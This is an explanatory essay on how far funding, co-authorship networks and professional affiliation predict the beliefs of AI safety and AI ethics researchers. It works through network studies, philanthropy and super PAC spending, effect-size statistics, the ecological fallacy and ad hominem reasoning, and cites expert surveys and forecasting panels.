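| Maximum steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
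| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller found that a chain of five or fewer steps connected 16.9% of the pairs with one author from each field. When they randomly shuffled the field labels across the same network, the expected figure was 21.5%. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries, and they conclude that something impedes collaboration between the fields.

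But pairs of ethics authors fell even further short of 21.5% than pairs of one safety author and one ethics author did. Only 15.0% were within five steps of each other, although both authors work in the same field. The shortfall between safety and ethics authors must therefore come partly from AI ethics authors being loosely connected to other authors in general. The shuffled labels may also have often fallen on mixed authors, who have probably published more and so have more co-authors.

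The evidence for a divide is stronger at three steps, where pairs from different fields were the least connected. By seven steps, the gap between these pairs and the average pair within a field was small enough to be due to chance. This pattern would fit two fields whose members seldom work together directly but share many indirect contacts.

### Is it a schism?

Roytburg and Miller call the divide a "schism" and say that a handful of people connect the two sides. The top 1% of authors by number of co-authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled among the researchers, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore reflects the structure of the whole network, in which a few prolific people connect everyone else.

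Roytburg and Miller also removed the 100 best-connected authors, after which none of the paths ran through the top 1%. They present this as a sign of fragility, but the figure also fell to zero in the shuffled and rewired networks, presumably because the 46 people in the top 1% were among the 100 removed.

Mixed authors make up 51% of those with two or more papers, but this is weak evidence against a schism because a single keyword can make someone mixed. The lists contain some very general keywords, such as "testing" and "validation" for safety and "transparency" for ethics, and people who publish more are more likely to match one by chance. The figure therefore doesn't establish that half of these authors belong to both communities, or that the other half belong firmly to one.

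Most importantly, the labels show what authors study, not what they believe. A researcher who studies prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that an AI will read) counts as a safety author, but may be working to protect a bank's chatbot and dismiss concerns about extinction. "Job automation" is an ethics keyword, although many people in AI safety now worry about it too.

The choice of conferences makes the safety label less informative than the ethics label. Two AI ethics conferences supplied 1,349 of the 6,442 papers. AI safety has no real equivalent, and Roytburg and Miller left out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The ethics authors therefore include the core of the AI ethics community, while many of the safety authors may be machine learning researchers with no ties to the LessWrong community.

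Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, sorted papers by source instead. Their 1,775 ethics papers come from the field's two main conferences. Their 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection, which they extended with work by 35 safety labs and individual researchers, including preprints. They used a language model to score how much each paper engaged with the other field and combined the concerns of both.

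Based on the model's scores, 95.4% of the papers fell into a category called "disengagement". Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 acknowledged the other field while pursuing a separate agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 were confrontational. Ethics papers were more likely to be confrontational, and safety papers were more likely to fall into either of the other two categories.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields. But a paper can fall into this category just because it never mentions the other field, and someone writing about a new training method has little reason to bring up facial recognition. The figure for confrontation is more informative. Fewer than 1% of the papers attack the other side, far less hostility than the two communities' quarrels on social media would suggest.

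Neither study can show whether co-authors hold similar beliefs. A researcher could find out by surveying the authors in Roytburg and Miller's network and checking whether people who have written together agree more than people who work on the same topic but have never met.

### Ties outside the conference papers

Ahmed and colleagues studied a wider range of ties in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (*First Monday*, 2024). They begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums and decides to work on the risks of AI. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and reads safety research on the same forums in the evenings. The student came to this career through the AI safety community, but might never write a conference paper and so would not appear in a co-authorship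 network.

Ahmed and colleagues argue that how the AI safety community recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other. For example, a forecast that AGI is near makes a career in safety seem urgent, and some of the people who choose that career go on to make more forecasts. Their argument explains how shared institutions could lead to shared beliefs, but they do not say how many people follow this path, or how many read the forums and disagree. They also cover only AI safety, so they give no reason to think that the community shapes its members more than AI ethics conferences or start-up incubators shape theirs.

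Grants funded part of this growth. In 2022, the FTX Future Fund supported many of the community's organisations, media projects and individuals, but it dissolved after FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, collapsed.

### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

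Foundations with broader social aims pay for much of the work on present harms. Omidyar Network (2025) announced in October that it and nine other foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, would spend $500 million over five years through a joint initiative called Humanity AI. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes an early round of awards and a further $10 million open to applicants in the summer. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* reports that the AI Now Institute and DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, were among nine organisations that received $500,000 each.

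Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. These sums don't measure how well funded the two communities are, because Humanity AI also covers the arts, education and security, and its members may make their own grants.

Companies support academics with computing power and jobs as well as money. According to Transformer, a university lab could train a language model with a few graphics chips less than a decade ago. Justen writes that only companies can now afford the computing power for the most advanced models. An academic who wants to study such models may need a company's hardware, whatever they think of the company. Some academics also work for companies, such as Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who works at both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind.

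Two rival networks fund election campaigns through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the Tech Right's network, wants light regulation and one national set of rules, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

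| Payer | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025, on track for over $1 billion in 2026 | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| Humanity AI | $500 million pledged over five years from October 2025 | AI's effects on democracy, work, education, the arts and security |
| Leading the Future | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025 | Electing supporters of light regulation |
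| Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First | Over $80 million raised by the end of June 2026 | Campaigning for stronger AI safeguards |

### From the payer to the belief

Someone who learns that Coefficient Giving pays for a researcher's work may conclude that the researcher fears an AI catastrophe. How good a guess this is depends on what connects the money to the opinion:

- **Selection.** Funders choose people who already agree with them.
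- **Influence.** Grants change what people say, and perhaps what they believe.
- **A shared payer and nothing more.** Grantees have a source of income in common, but their opinions are no more alike than those of similar people without grants.

Suppose 80 of a funder's 100 grantees say that AI could cause human extinction. If selection explains this, about 80 of them would have said so before they applied. If influence explains part of it, perhaps 50 would have said so before they applied, and another 30 adopted the view after receiving their grants. If the funding is unrelated to their views, about 80 in 100 similar researchers without grants would also say so.

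Funding predicts a grantee's opinion equally well whether selection or influence explains the link, but the difference matters when judging whether that opinion is independent evidence about AI. If 80 researchers became worried separately and then found the same funder, their agreement is more persuasive than if they became worried because their salaries depended on it.

The simplest way to separate these explanations is to compare what grantees wrote before and after their first grant. A stronger test would also follow applicants who narrowly missed out. If the two groups held the same views when they applied but differed two years later, the grant or the contacts that came with it probably caused the difference. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", so it should have a long list of unsuccessful applicants to study. Anonymous surveys could also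 show whether grantees express different views in private than in public.

The evidence so far suggests that selection plays a large part in AI safety. Coefficient Giving looks for people who want to start ambitious safety projects, and many of them presumably cared about the subject already. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after their first conversation. Tsimerman wants top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and if he is worried about AI, a grant that came so quickly can hardly be the reason.

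Money clearly influences what organisations do. The same post describes how staff encourage grantees to propose larger budgets and to spend more on computing power and salaries. This affects an organisation's size but may not change what its people believe. However, as an organisation grows on one funder's money, it has more to lose by contradicting that funder.

The end of the FTX Future Fund was an unplanned test of whether funding shapes opinions. If grantees had cared about AI risk only because of the grants, they might have lost interest once the money stopped. Ahmed and colleagues found the community "still going strong" after the bankruptcy. This is only weak evidence against the idea that opinions follow funding, since Open Philanthropy was still making grants and grantees had reason to stay on good terms with it.

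The programme that made a grant is also more informative than the funder's name. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion across all causes in 2025, so AI safety received about a third. Much of the rest goes to causes such as global health and farm animal welfare, so a malaria researcher and an alignment researcher may have nothing in common except their funder.

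### Epoch AI and Mechanize

In April 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress and publishes forecasts, to found Mechanize. The start-up's goal is to automate work throughout the economy. Open Philanthropy had funded Epoch for years, so someone guessing the researchers' views from their funder would probably have expected them to be wary of speeding up AI.

The reaction on the Effective Altruism Forum shows how many people had made that guess, or at least relied on it. A post in *casebash's Shortform* that seems to be about this case argued that forecasting organisations should be more careful about whom they hire, now that three people had left the same one for a start-up. It called the departures "a massive burning of the commons". The discussion also suggested that the prospect of wealth might have distorted the three people's judgement without their noticing,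 but offered no evidence.

Another possible explanation is that the three never shared their funder's fears, in which case they had only a funder in common with the people they disappointed. Or they may have changed their minds while studying AI progress, as forecasters sometimes should. Readers can check which is true by comparing what the three published before 2025 with what they have said since.

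The founders' affiliation was a fair guide to how powerful they expect AI to become, though a poor one to what they would do about it. They started a company to automate the economy, so they evidently think AI can do most human work, a possibility the AI safety community takes equally seriously.

If forecasting organisations followed casebash's advice and screened applicants for their views, an employer's name would be better evidence of what its staff believe. Screening would also make their forecasts less useful, because a sceptic who knew that Epoch, for example, hired only people who worried about AI would have good reason to ignore its numbers.

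Coefficient Giving continued to support Epoch, later recommending a renewal of $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four years. One famous case also cannot show how often such guesses fail, since people talk about it because it surprised them. Finding out would require tracing everyone who has worked at Epoch, including those who went on to safety organisations and attracted no attention.

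### When the money has several sources

Public First Action, often described as Anthropic's side of the election fight, had received about three-quarters of its money from other donors by the end of June 2026. It had raised more than $80 million by then, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). In July, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million. The company is clearly a major backer, but attributing all of the group's positions to it would ignore most of the donors.

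Humanity AI pools money from ten foundations, which makes it hard to connect a grantee to any one of them. Its $500,000 awards went to the AI Now Institute and DAIR, but also to Student Defense and the Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism. A shared grant from this fund suggests that each organisation's work has some bearing on AI and the public interest, but it does not show whether a journalist supported by the Pulitzer Center agrees with Gebru about AGI.

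Berger reports that more than $200 million of the money Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. A grantee may not know which donor its money came from, let alone agree with that donor.

Election spending is an even less reliable guide to the beneficiary's views, because candidates do not choose which super PACs support them. In June 2026, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who, as Stan notes, had also campaigned on AI safety. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from Leading the Future's attacks on Bores that Lasher opposed regulation.

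The networks also spend money on politicians they hope to win over. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces their approach to a cryptocurrency super PAC that supported "allies or potential allies from both parties". By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats. It may have supported some of these likely winners to gain allies in Congress, rather than because they already agreed with it.

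Large donations, such as those Andreessen and Horowitz made to Leading the Future, are better evidence of what the donor wants, since people rarely spend millions on policies they oppose. A decision to stop donating is harder to interpret. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that he had no plans to give the network a second $25 million. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes his reason, that it had become "so much of a distraction", so he may still want the same laws.

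### Critics of the funding networks

Each group has critics who think that money explains its opinions. AFP's guide on eNCA reports that accelerationists call AI safety a front for companies that want to crush their rivals. The charge doesn't fit the movement's origins, because Open Philanthropy made AI risk an official area of grantmaking five years before Anthropic existed. It is more plausible for the recent campaigns, since Anthropic pays for some of them and could benefit from the rules they promote. That would give the company a commercial motive, though people there could also fear AI.

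Many in AI ethics object that spending on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people whom AI already harms, which Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument. The argument is plausible for attention, because news coverage is limited. Whether it holds for money depends on what donors would otherwise fund. If Coefficient Giving stopped funding AI safety, it might give more to malaria prevention or animal welfare and nothing to research on algorithmic bias. The argument is stronger for government grants and university posts, because AI safety and AI ethics may compete for them directly.

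Some people in AI safety have the opposite complaint about Coefficient Giving, that it is too close to Anthropic and too reluctant to fund anyone who wants to stop AI companies. If they are right, its grants favour one wing of the community, and a study that sampled AI safety researchers from its list of grantees would make the community look friendlier to AI companies than it is.

Coefficient Giving says it has grown rapidly because powerful AI may arrive within a few years. It adds that moving money is not its goal and that it puts impact first when the two conflict. Any funder would say this, so it is weak evidence of sincerity. The organisation's early scepticism about AI risk is better evidence, because a body set up to promote the idea would probably not have begun by doubting it.

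Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts OpenAI, Anthropic and individuals such as Andreessen and Brockman as one small group of donors with a financial interest in how governments regulate AI, without separating the two sides in the elections. By its calculation, they had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. This total is much higher than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races, partly because it counts money given and not only money spent.

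Anthropic replies that both of its donations were solely for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action cannot use them to influence an election. Even with this restriction, money for education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Sledge reports that Dario Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First network. Public First Action's organisers told Axios that a late surge in donations came from people angry about the super PACs' attacks on candidates who favour regulation. If so, those donors may share little besides a dislike of Leading the Future.

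## What it means for affiliation to predict a belief

Affiliation predicts a belief to the extent that knowing someone's affiliation improves a guess about whether they hold that belief. How much it improves the guess depends on how good the guess already was. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so guessing "agrees" for every expert would be right 77% of the time. If 80% of a funder's grantees also agree, knowing that someone has a grant from that funder barely improves the guess, even though the guess is usually right.

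### Gaps, overlap and variance

Statisticians have several ways to measure how far groups differ, and the results can look contradictory because they answer different questions.

| Measure | Formula | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised gap (Cohen's d) | (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation within the groups | How far apart the averages are, compared with how much people in the same group differ |
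| Overlap | 2 × Φ(−d ÷ 2), where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x | How much of the two groups' spread of answers coincides |
| Variance explained (η², eta squared) | variance of the group averages ÷ variance of all answers | How much smaller the squared errors become when a guesser knows each person's group |

Height illustrates the first measure, d. Dick, Comer and colleagues (2025) report in *Meaningful Associations Redux* that the height difference between 19-year-old men and women in an American health survey has a d of 1.03. Most people can see a difference of that size without measuring, yet many women are taller than many men.

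The overlap formula assumes both groups' answers follow bell curves of equal width. In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) point out that even a d of 0.8, which psychologists conventionally call large, leaves an overlap of 69%. They compared groups of people from 60 countries on 22 values and attitudes and found an average overlap of more than 90%.

Two groups can overlap little and still lean the same way. The widest gap Hanel and colleagues found in trust in science was between India and Libya, with a d of 1.60 and an overlap of 42%. But Indians averaged 6.05 and Libyans 8.92 on a ten-point scale, so both groups tended to trust science.

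*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* (Lakens, 2013) describes variance explained as the proportion of the variation in answers that goes with group membership. Unlike Cohen's d, it can cover more than two groups. It ranges from 0%, where all groups have the same average and knowing someone's group does not help predict their answer, to 100%, where everyone in a group gives the same answer.

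### A worked example

Field published the average answers of safety researchers, academics and industry staff on a five-point agreement scale, which are enough to estimate how much of the variance occupation explains. The three groups made up 9.3%, 66.3% and 16.3% of his sample, and dividing each share by their total, 91.9%, makes the shares sum to one.

| | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
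|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled share | 0.101 | 0.721 | 0.177 |
| **"Catastrophic risks are overstated"** | | | |
| Average answer | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Distance from the overall average (3.15) | −1.58 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Distance squared × share | 0.253 | 0.010 | 0.031 |
| **"Self-preservation drives will emerge"** | | | |
| Average answer | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Distance from the overall average (3.39) | 0.32 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
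| Distance squared × share | 0.0105 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |

The overall averages weight each occupation by its share. They are close to the 3.13 and 3.39 that Field reports for the whole sample, which includes a few people in other jobs.

For the first statement, the last row adds up to 0.294. The standard deviation of all answers was 1.19, so their variance was 1.19², or 1.416. Occupation therefore explains 0.294/1.416, or about 21%, of the variance. For the second statement, the last row adds up to 0.0117 and the variance was 1.03², or 1.061, so occupation explains about 1%.

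In practice, 21% is a modest improvement. Someone who guessed 3.15 for every expert on the first statement would typically be off by 1.19 points. Guessing the average for each expert's occupation would reduce that to 1.06. On the second statement, the error would fall only from 1.03 to 1.02.

The same calculation for Field's other seven statements gives results in between:

| Statement, shortened | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff | Variance explained |
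|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always turn AIs off | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 | 14% |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 | 9% |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 9% |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 | 7% |
| Researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 | 5% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 | 5% |
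| Safety work slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2% |

Across all nine statements, occupation explains an average of 8% of the variation in opinion. Some of that is noise, because three groups in a sample this small would explain between 2% and 3% on average even if occupation had nothing to do with opinion. Occupation explains the most for the statement about overstated risks, so quoting that result alone would exaggerate how well an expert's job predicts their opinions.

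### Small groups that stand out

Safety researchers differ from academics more than the 21% may suggest. Their average on the first statement was 1.70 points lower, or about 1.4 times the standard deviation of all answers. Cohen's d is larger, at 1.6, because it uses the standard deviation within occupations, which is about 1.06. If the answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen academic would have an 87% chance of agreeing more strongly than a randomly chosen safety researcher that the risks are overstated.

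Occupation explains little of the variance because that measure averages over the whole sample, and only a tenth of the sample were safety researchers. Knowing that someone is a safety researcher cuts the typical error in guessing their belief from about 1.9 points to 1.06, assuming that safety researchers differ among themselves as much as other experts do. Knowing that someone is an academic hardly changes the guess, because academics make up most of the sample and their average is close to the overall average.

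McGrath and Meyer, in *When Effect Sizes Disagree*, give a formula for the effect of group size. If p is one group's share of the sample and q is everyone else's, the correlation between membership and the answer is

r = d ÷ √(d² + 1 ÷ (p × q))

and r² is the variance explained. With d at 1.6, membership explains 39% of the variance if the group is half the sample, 19% if it is a tenth and 2.5% if it is a hundredth. The people in the group are equally distinctive in all three cases.

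The gap is the more useful measure for a journalist about to interview a safety researcher, while someone who wants to know why AI experts in general disagree needs the variance explained. The variance explained also depends on whom Field emailed. He sent the survey to a fellowship for safety researchers, so they may be a larger share of his sample than of AI experts as a whole. If they are, occupation would explain less of the variance among all AI experts than it does in his data.

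### How far to trust the example

The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, because all nine averages are multiples of 1/7 (1.57 is 11 ÷ 7). Seven answers that sum to 11 must include at least three 1s. If one person who answered 1 had answered 5 instead, the group's average would have been 2.14 and occupation would have explained about 10% of the variance rather than 21%.

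Small samples also tend to inflate variance explained, even when nobody's answer is unusual. Lakens describes a correction, omega squared, which lowers the 21% to between 18% and 19%. For the statement about self-preservation drives, the corrected figure is below zero, so there is no sign of a link with occupation in the data.

Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship, so they may agree with each other more than safety researchers in general do. That would make occupation look like a better predictor of beliefs than it is.

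Occupation is also a rough substitute for worldview, since academics include people as far apart on existential risk as Bengio and Narayanan. Sorting experts by worldview might explain much more of the variance, provided the groups were not defined by the belief in question. Field did not ask respondents which community they belonged to, so the survey can't settle this.

### From group to belief, and from belief to group

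Readers sometimes infer affiliation from belief, concluding that someone who expects an AI catastrophe belongs to the AI safety community. This inference can be much stronger or weaker than the one from affiliation to belief, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people who work on AI belong to the AI safety community, and that 80% of members and 20% of non-members expect a catastrophe. Then 80 members and 180 non-members expect one, or 260 people in all. Learning that someone is a member raises the chance that they expect a catastrophe from 26% to 80%. But learning that someone expects a catastrophe raises the chance that they are a member only from 10% to 31%, because 80 of the 260 are members.

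Bayes' theorem gives the general rule for the second inference:

chance of membership, given the belief = (share of members who hold the belief × members' share of everyone) ÷ share of everyone who holds the belief

The next table changes one assumption at a time. All the numbers are invented, and 80% of members hold the belief in every row.

| Invented case | Chance of the belief, before and after learning of membership | Chance of membership, before and after learning of the belief |
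|---|---|---|
| 100 members, 20% of others hold the belief | 26% → 80% | 10% → 31% |
| 10 members, 20% of others hold it | 21% → 80% | 1% → 4% |
| 100 members, 5% of others hold it | 13% → 80% | 10% → 64% |
| 100 members, 75% of others hold it | 76% → 80% | 10% → 11% |

Making a group smaller hardly affects how well we can guess a member's beliefs, but it makes guessing membership from a belief much less reliable. A belief is good evidence of membership if it is common among members and rare outside the group. If most outsiders hold it too, knowing whether someone is a member tells us little about whether they hold the belief, and vice versa.

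A belief can also be distinctive of a group without being common in it. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of Florida, which is known for its elderly residents. People over 65 are more common there than in the rest of the United States, but they make up only about 17% of the population. The paper measures distinctiveness by dividing a trait's frequency in the group by its frequency in a comparison group. Suppose 20% of accelerationists wanted machines to replace humanity, compared with 2% of other people. The belief would be highly distinctive, with a ratio of ten, but anyone who attributed it to a random accelerationist would be wrong four times out of five.

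### The ecological fallacy

A fact about groups may not hold for the individuals in them. W. S. Robinson demonstrated this in *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), using illiteracy figures from the 1930 US census. He compared correlations across individuals with "ecological" correlations, which treat each region or state as a single case.

About 9.9% of foreign-born people aged ten or over could not read and write, compared with 3.1% of people born in the country, a weak correlation of .118 among individuals between being born abroad and being illiterate. But across the nine census regions, the correlation between the percentage of residents who were foreign-born and the percentage who were illiterate was −.619. Someone with only the regional figures would have concluded that immigrants were more literate than other Americans. The regional correlation was probably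 negative because immigrants tended to settle in regions where most other people could read.

In *Ecological Correlations*, Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was .203 among individuals, .773 across states and .946 across regions. He explains that regional percentages do not show how many people have both traits. For example, New England had 76,000 Black residents aged ten or over and 244,000 illiterate ones. Those totals are compatible with any number of illiterate Black residents from zero to 76,000, and the actual number was about 4,000.

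Robinson also derived a formula that connects the two levels:

r(groups) = [r(everyone) − r(within groups) × √(1 − η²ₓ) × √(1 − η²ᵧ)] ÷ (ηₓ × ηᵧ)

Here η²ₓ and η²ᵧ are the shares of variance in the two traits that the grouping explains, as in the worked example, and r(within groups) is the average correlation between the traits among members of the same group. Suppose worldview groups explain 10% of the variance in each of two beliefs. If the beliefs correlate at .20 among all individuals and at .15 within groups, the correlation between the group averages is .65. Two beliefs that are weakly correlated among individuals can therefore look strongly correlated in a chart that shows only group averages.

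In Field's averages, for example, safety researchers were the most likely to think that some AIs may be moral patients and the least likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, while industry staff were at the other end on both. Across the three occupations, weighted by size, the averages for these two beliefs correlate at −.99, but with only three averages, one unusual group is enough to produce a correlation near 1 or −1. Among individuals, Field found that opinions on moral patients barely correlated with the other beliefs, so the averages don't show that an expert who dismisses catastrophic risk also dismisses the welfare of AIs.

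A related error, the fallacy of division, is to assume that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of an excellent team of investigators, whose members need not all be excellent researchers. Similarly, Anthropic's donations to Public First Action do not show that every engineer at the company wants stronger AI regulation.

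Group averages are still useful for guessing what someone believes. If a journalist knows only that someone is a safety researcher, the average for safety researchers is a sensible place to start. But it is a mistake to treat that guess as knowledge about the person, or to assume that beliefs correlated across groups are also correlated among individuals.

### Predicting a belief and dismissing it

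Predicting what someone believes, even perfectly, does not show whether the belief is true. People debating AI often confuse the two, as when they answer an argument about extinction by saying that Coefficient Giving pays the person who made it.

Philosophers call this a circumstantial ad hominem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as alleging that a position rests on self-interest rather than good evidence. Its example is a factory owner's study that finds the factory's pollution is within legal limits. The owner benefits from that result, but the study may still be sound. The charge is easy to make against either side in the AI debate. Safety researchers' jobs depend on people taking the risks seriously, and AI companies make more money if governments do not.

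Interests matter when someone asks to be trusted, so Lander University's *Ad Hominem and Related Fallacies* covers both fallacious and nonfallacious uses of ad hominem arguments. A researcher's funding is relevant when the researcher says only that an AI catastrophe is likely, because the reader then has to judge how reliable the researcher is. If the researcher sets out verifiable premises, the reader can check them regardless of who wrote them.

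Bayesian reasoning also limits how far distrust should go. If a lobbyist would say that AI is safe whether or not it was, the statement is not evidence either way, and a listener should neither lower nor raise their estimate of the danger because of it. By the same logic, a statement that goes against what the speaker's group usually says can be especially informative, because the affiliation does not explain it.

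Guilt by association discredits a speaker by citing someone else's faults rather than the speaker's own interests. According to a text on argument from Oklahoma State University, a critic who uses it must give reasons to believe both that the association exists and that it is relevant. Sam Bankman-Fried did have ties to effective altruism, since his FTX Future Fund paid for many AI safety projects. Whether those ties are relevant depends on the question. His fraud is relevant to how carefully the movement chose its donors, but not to whether an advanced AI would resist being switched off.

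A 2023 dispute in Canada illustrates this distinction. The news outlet The Logic published an article called "Doom Inc." about people who work on AI safety. AIGS Canada, a nonprofit that works on AI governance and safety, objected in *AIGS's rebuttal to The Logic's article "Doom Inc."* that the article insinuated bad motives and targeted effective altruism and Open Philanthropy. Reporting on who funds a movement is a normal part of journalism, and readers can use it to decide how much to rely on the movement's word, but it doesn't answer the movement's arguments. Likewise, it wouldn't be fair to reject the rebuttal just because an AI safety group wrote it.

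Critics can also dispute a group's ideas without questioning its motives. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that longtermism and effective altruism have weaknesses when applied to AI's social and political effects, and that superintelligence gets too much attention. But AlgorithmWatch also says it takes long-term risks seriously, though a reader might have expected it to dismiss them because it focuses on AI's present and near-future effects.

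People from different groups sometimes make the same argument. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda et al., 2025) lists Gebru, Nick Clegg and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among those who argue that talk of existential risk is a distraction. Clegg is a former executive at Meta, which develops AI, while Gebru is one of the industry's best-known critics. Whether the argument is right doesn't depend on who makes it, so someone who accepts it from Gebru but rejects it from Clegg is judging the speakers.

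## What surveys and forecasts show

Researchers who survey AI experts rarely ask them which worldview group they belong to. Most figures compare professions, or groups that researchers selected for their opinions. Professions hardly differ in what they expect from AI, but the expectations of groups selected by opinion can differ more than a hundredfold.

### The expert panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a monthly survey about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three waves. The panel had 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy professionals. It also included 60 superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the American public.

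Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey. Accurate forecasters also win prizes, which gives experts a reason to report what they expect rather than what their side would like to hear, although many of the questions won't be settled for years.

Murphy and colleagues compared the professions on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower number clearly meant faster or slower AI progress. Four professions make six pairs, which gives 408 comparisons. Of these, 32 (7.8%) were statistically significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard to interpret because the comparisons overlap, since the same people answered several related questions. Murphy and colleagues conclude that the professions do not differ systematically, which goes against the common belief that economists are sceptical about AI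 and people in the industry expect fast progress.

They caution that comparisons between such small groups could miss real differences. With 70 people in each of two professions, a standard test would miss a gap of a third of a standard deviation about half the time. But a gap of that size would explain less than 3% of the variance in their forecasts, so profession is a poor guide to these forecasts even if the tests missed some differences.

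Individual experts disagreed widely. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and another quarter said 30% or more. A quarter also predicted that drugs discovered with AI would account for at least half of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while another quarter predicted less than 10%.

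Many panelists were also unsure of their own forecasts. For most questions about quantities, each panelist gave low, middle and high estimates, so Murphy and colleagues could separate disagreement between people from each person's uncertainty. Suppose one expert expects AI to assist with 10% of working hours and another expects 30%, and each allows for an error of 10 points (one standard deviation). Their central estimates are each 10 points from the average, which gives a variance of 100. Each person's uncertainty also has a variance of 100, so disagreement and uncertainty each account for half of the total variance.

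Across the real questions, disagreement between individual forecasters accounted for 51% of the variation, and forecasters' own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. A group label could therefore explain at most 51% of the variation, because it can't reduce a person's own uncertainty. On working hours, the experts' low and high estimates had medians of 9% and 28%, almost the same range as the middle half of the experts' forecasts covered. An expert who finds both numbers plausible doesn't fit well under "optimist" or "sceptic".

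### Professions are not worldview groups

The panel's policy professionals include staff of the AI Now Institute, which is part of the AI ethics community; the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter; and the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technology. Worldview groups could therefore differ widely even where the professions have similar averages.

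Murphy and colleagues recorded one tie that comes closer to a worldview, a connection to effective altruism. They defined it broadly to avoid missing anyone, counting people who identified with the movement or publicly endorsed it, people who had received its funding or whose employer had, and anyone whose work focuses on AI safety or existential risk. About 14% of the experts they originally planned to invite had such a tie, compared with 28% of those who replied.

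This could have distorted the results, so they gave the overrepresented people less weight. In the first wave, this reduced the share of experts with effective altruist ties from 28% to 12%. If their forecasts had averaged one standard deviation higher than everyone else's, the reweighting would have lowered the average forecast by about 0.16 standard deviations. Half of the actual shifts in the median forecasts were between −0.07 and +0.01 standard deviations. This suggests that, on most questions, experts with these ties differed from the rest by less than half a standard deviation.

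That estimate is rough because the reweighting also changed the balance of age, gender and employer. It doubled the weight of staff at leading AI companies, which may have cancelled out part of the effect. Comparing the two groups directly would be better. The first three waves also left out extinction, a topic on which people with effective altruist ties are more likely to stand out, and covered general progress, science and the adoption of AI instead.

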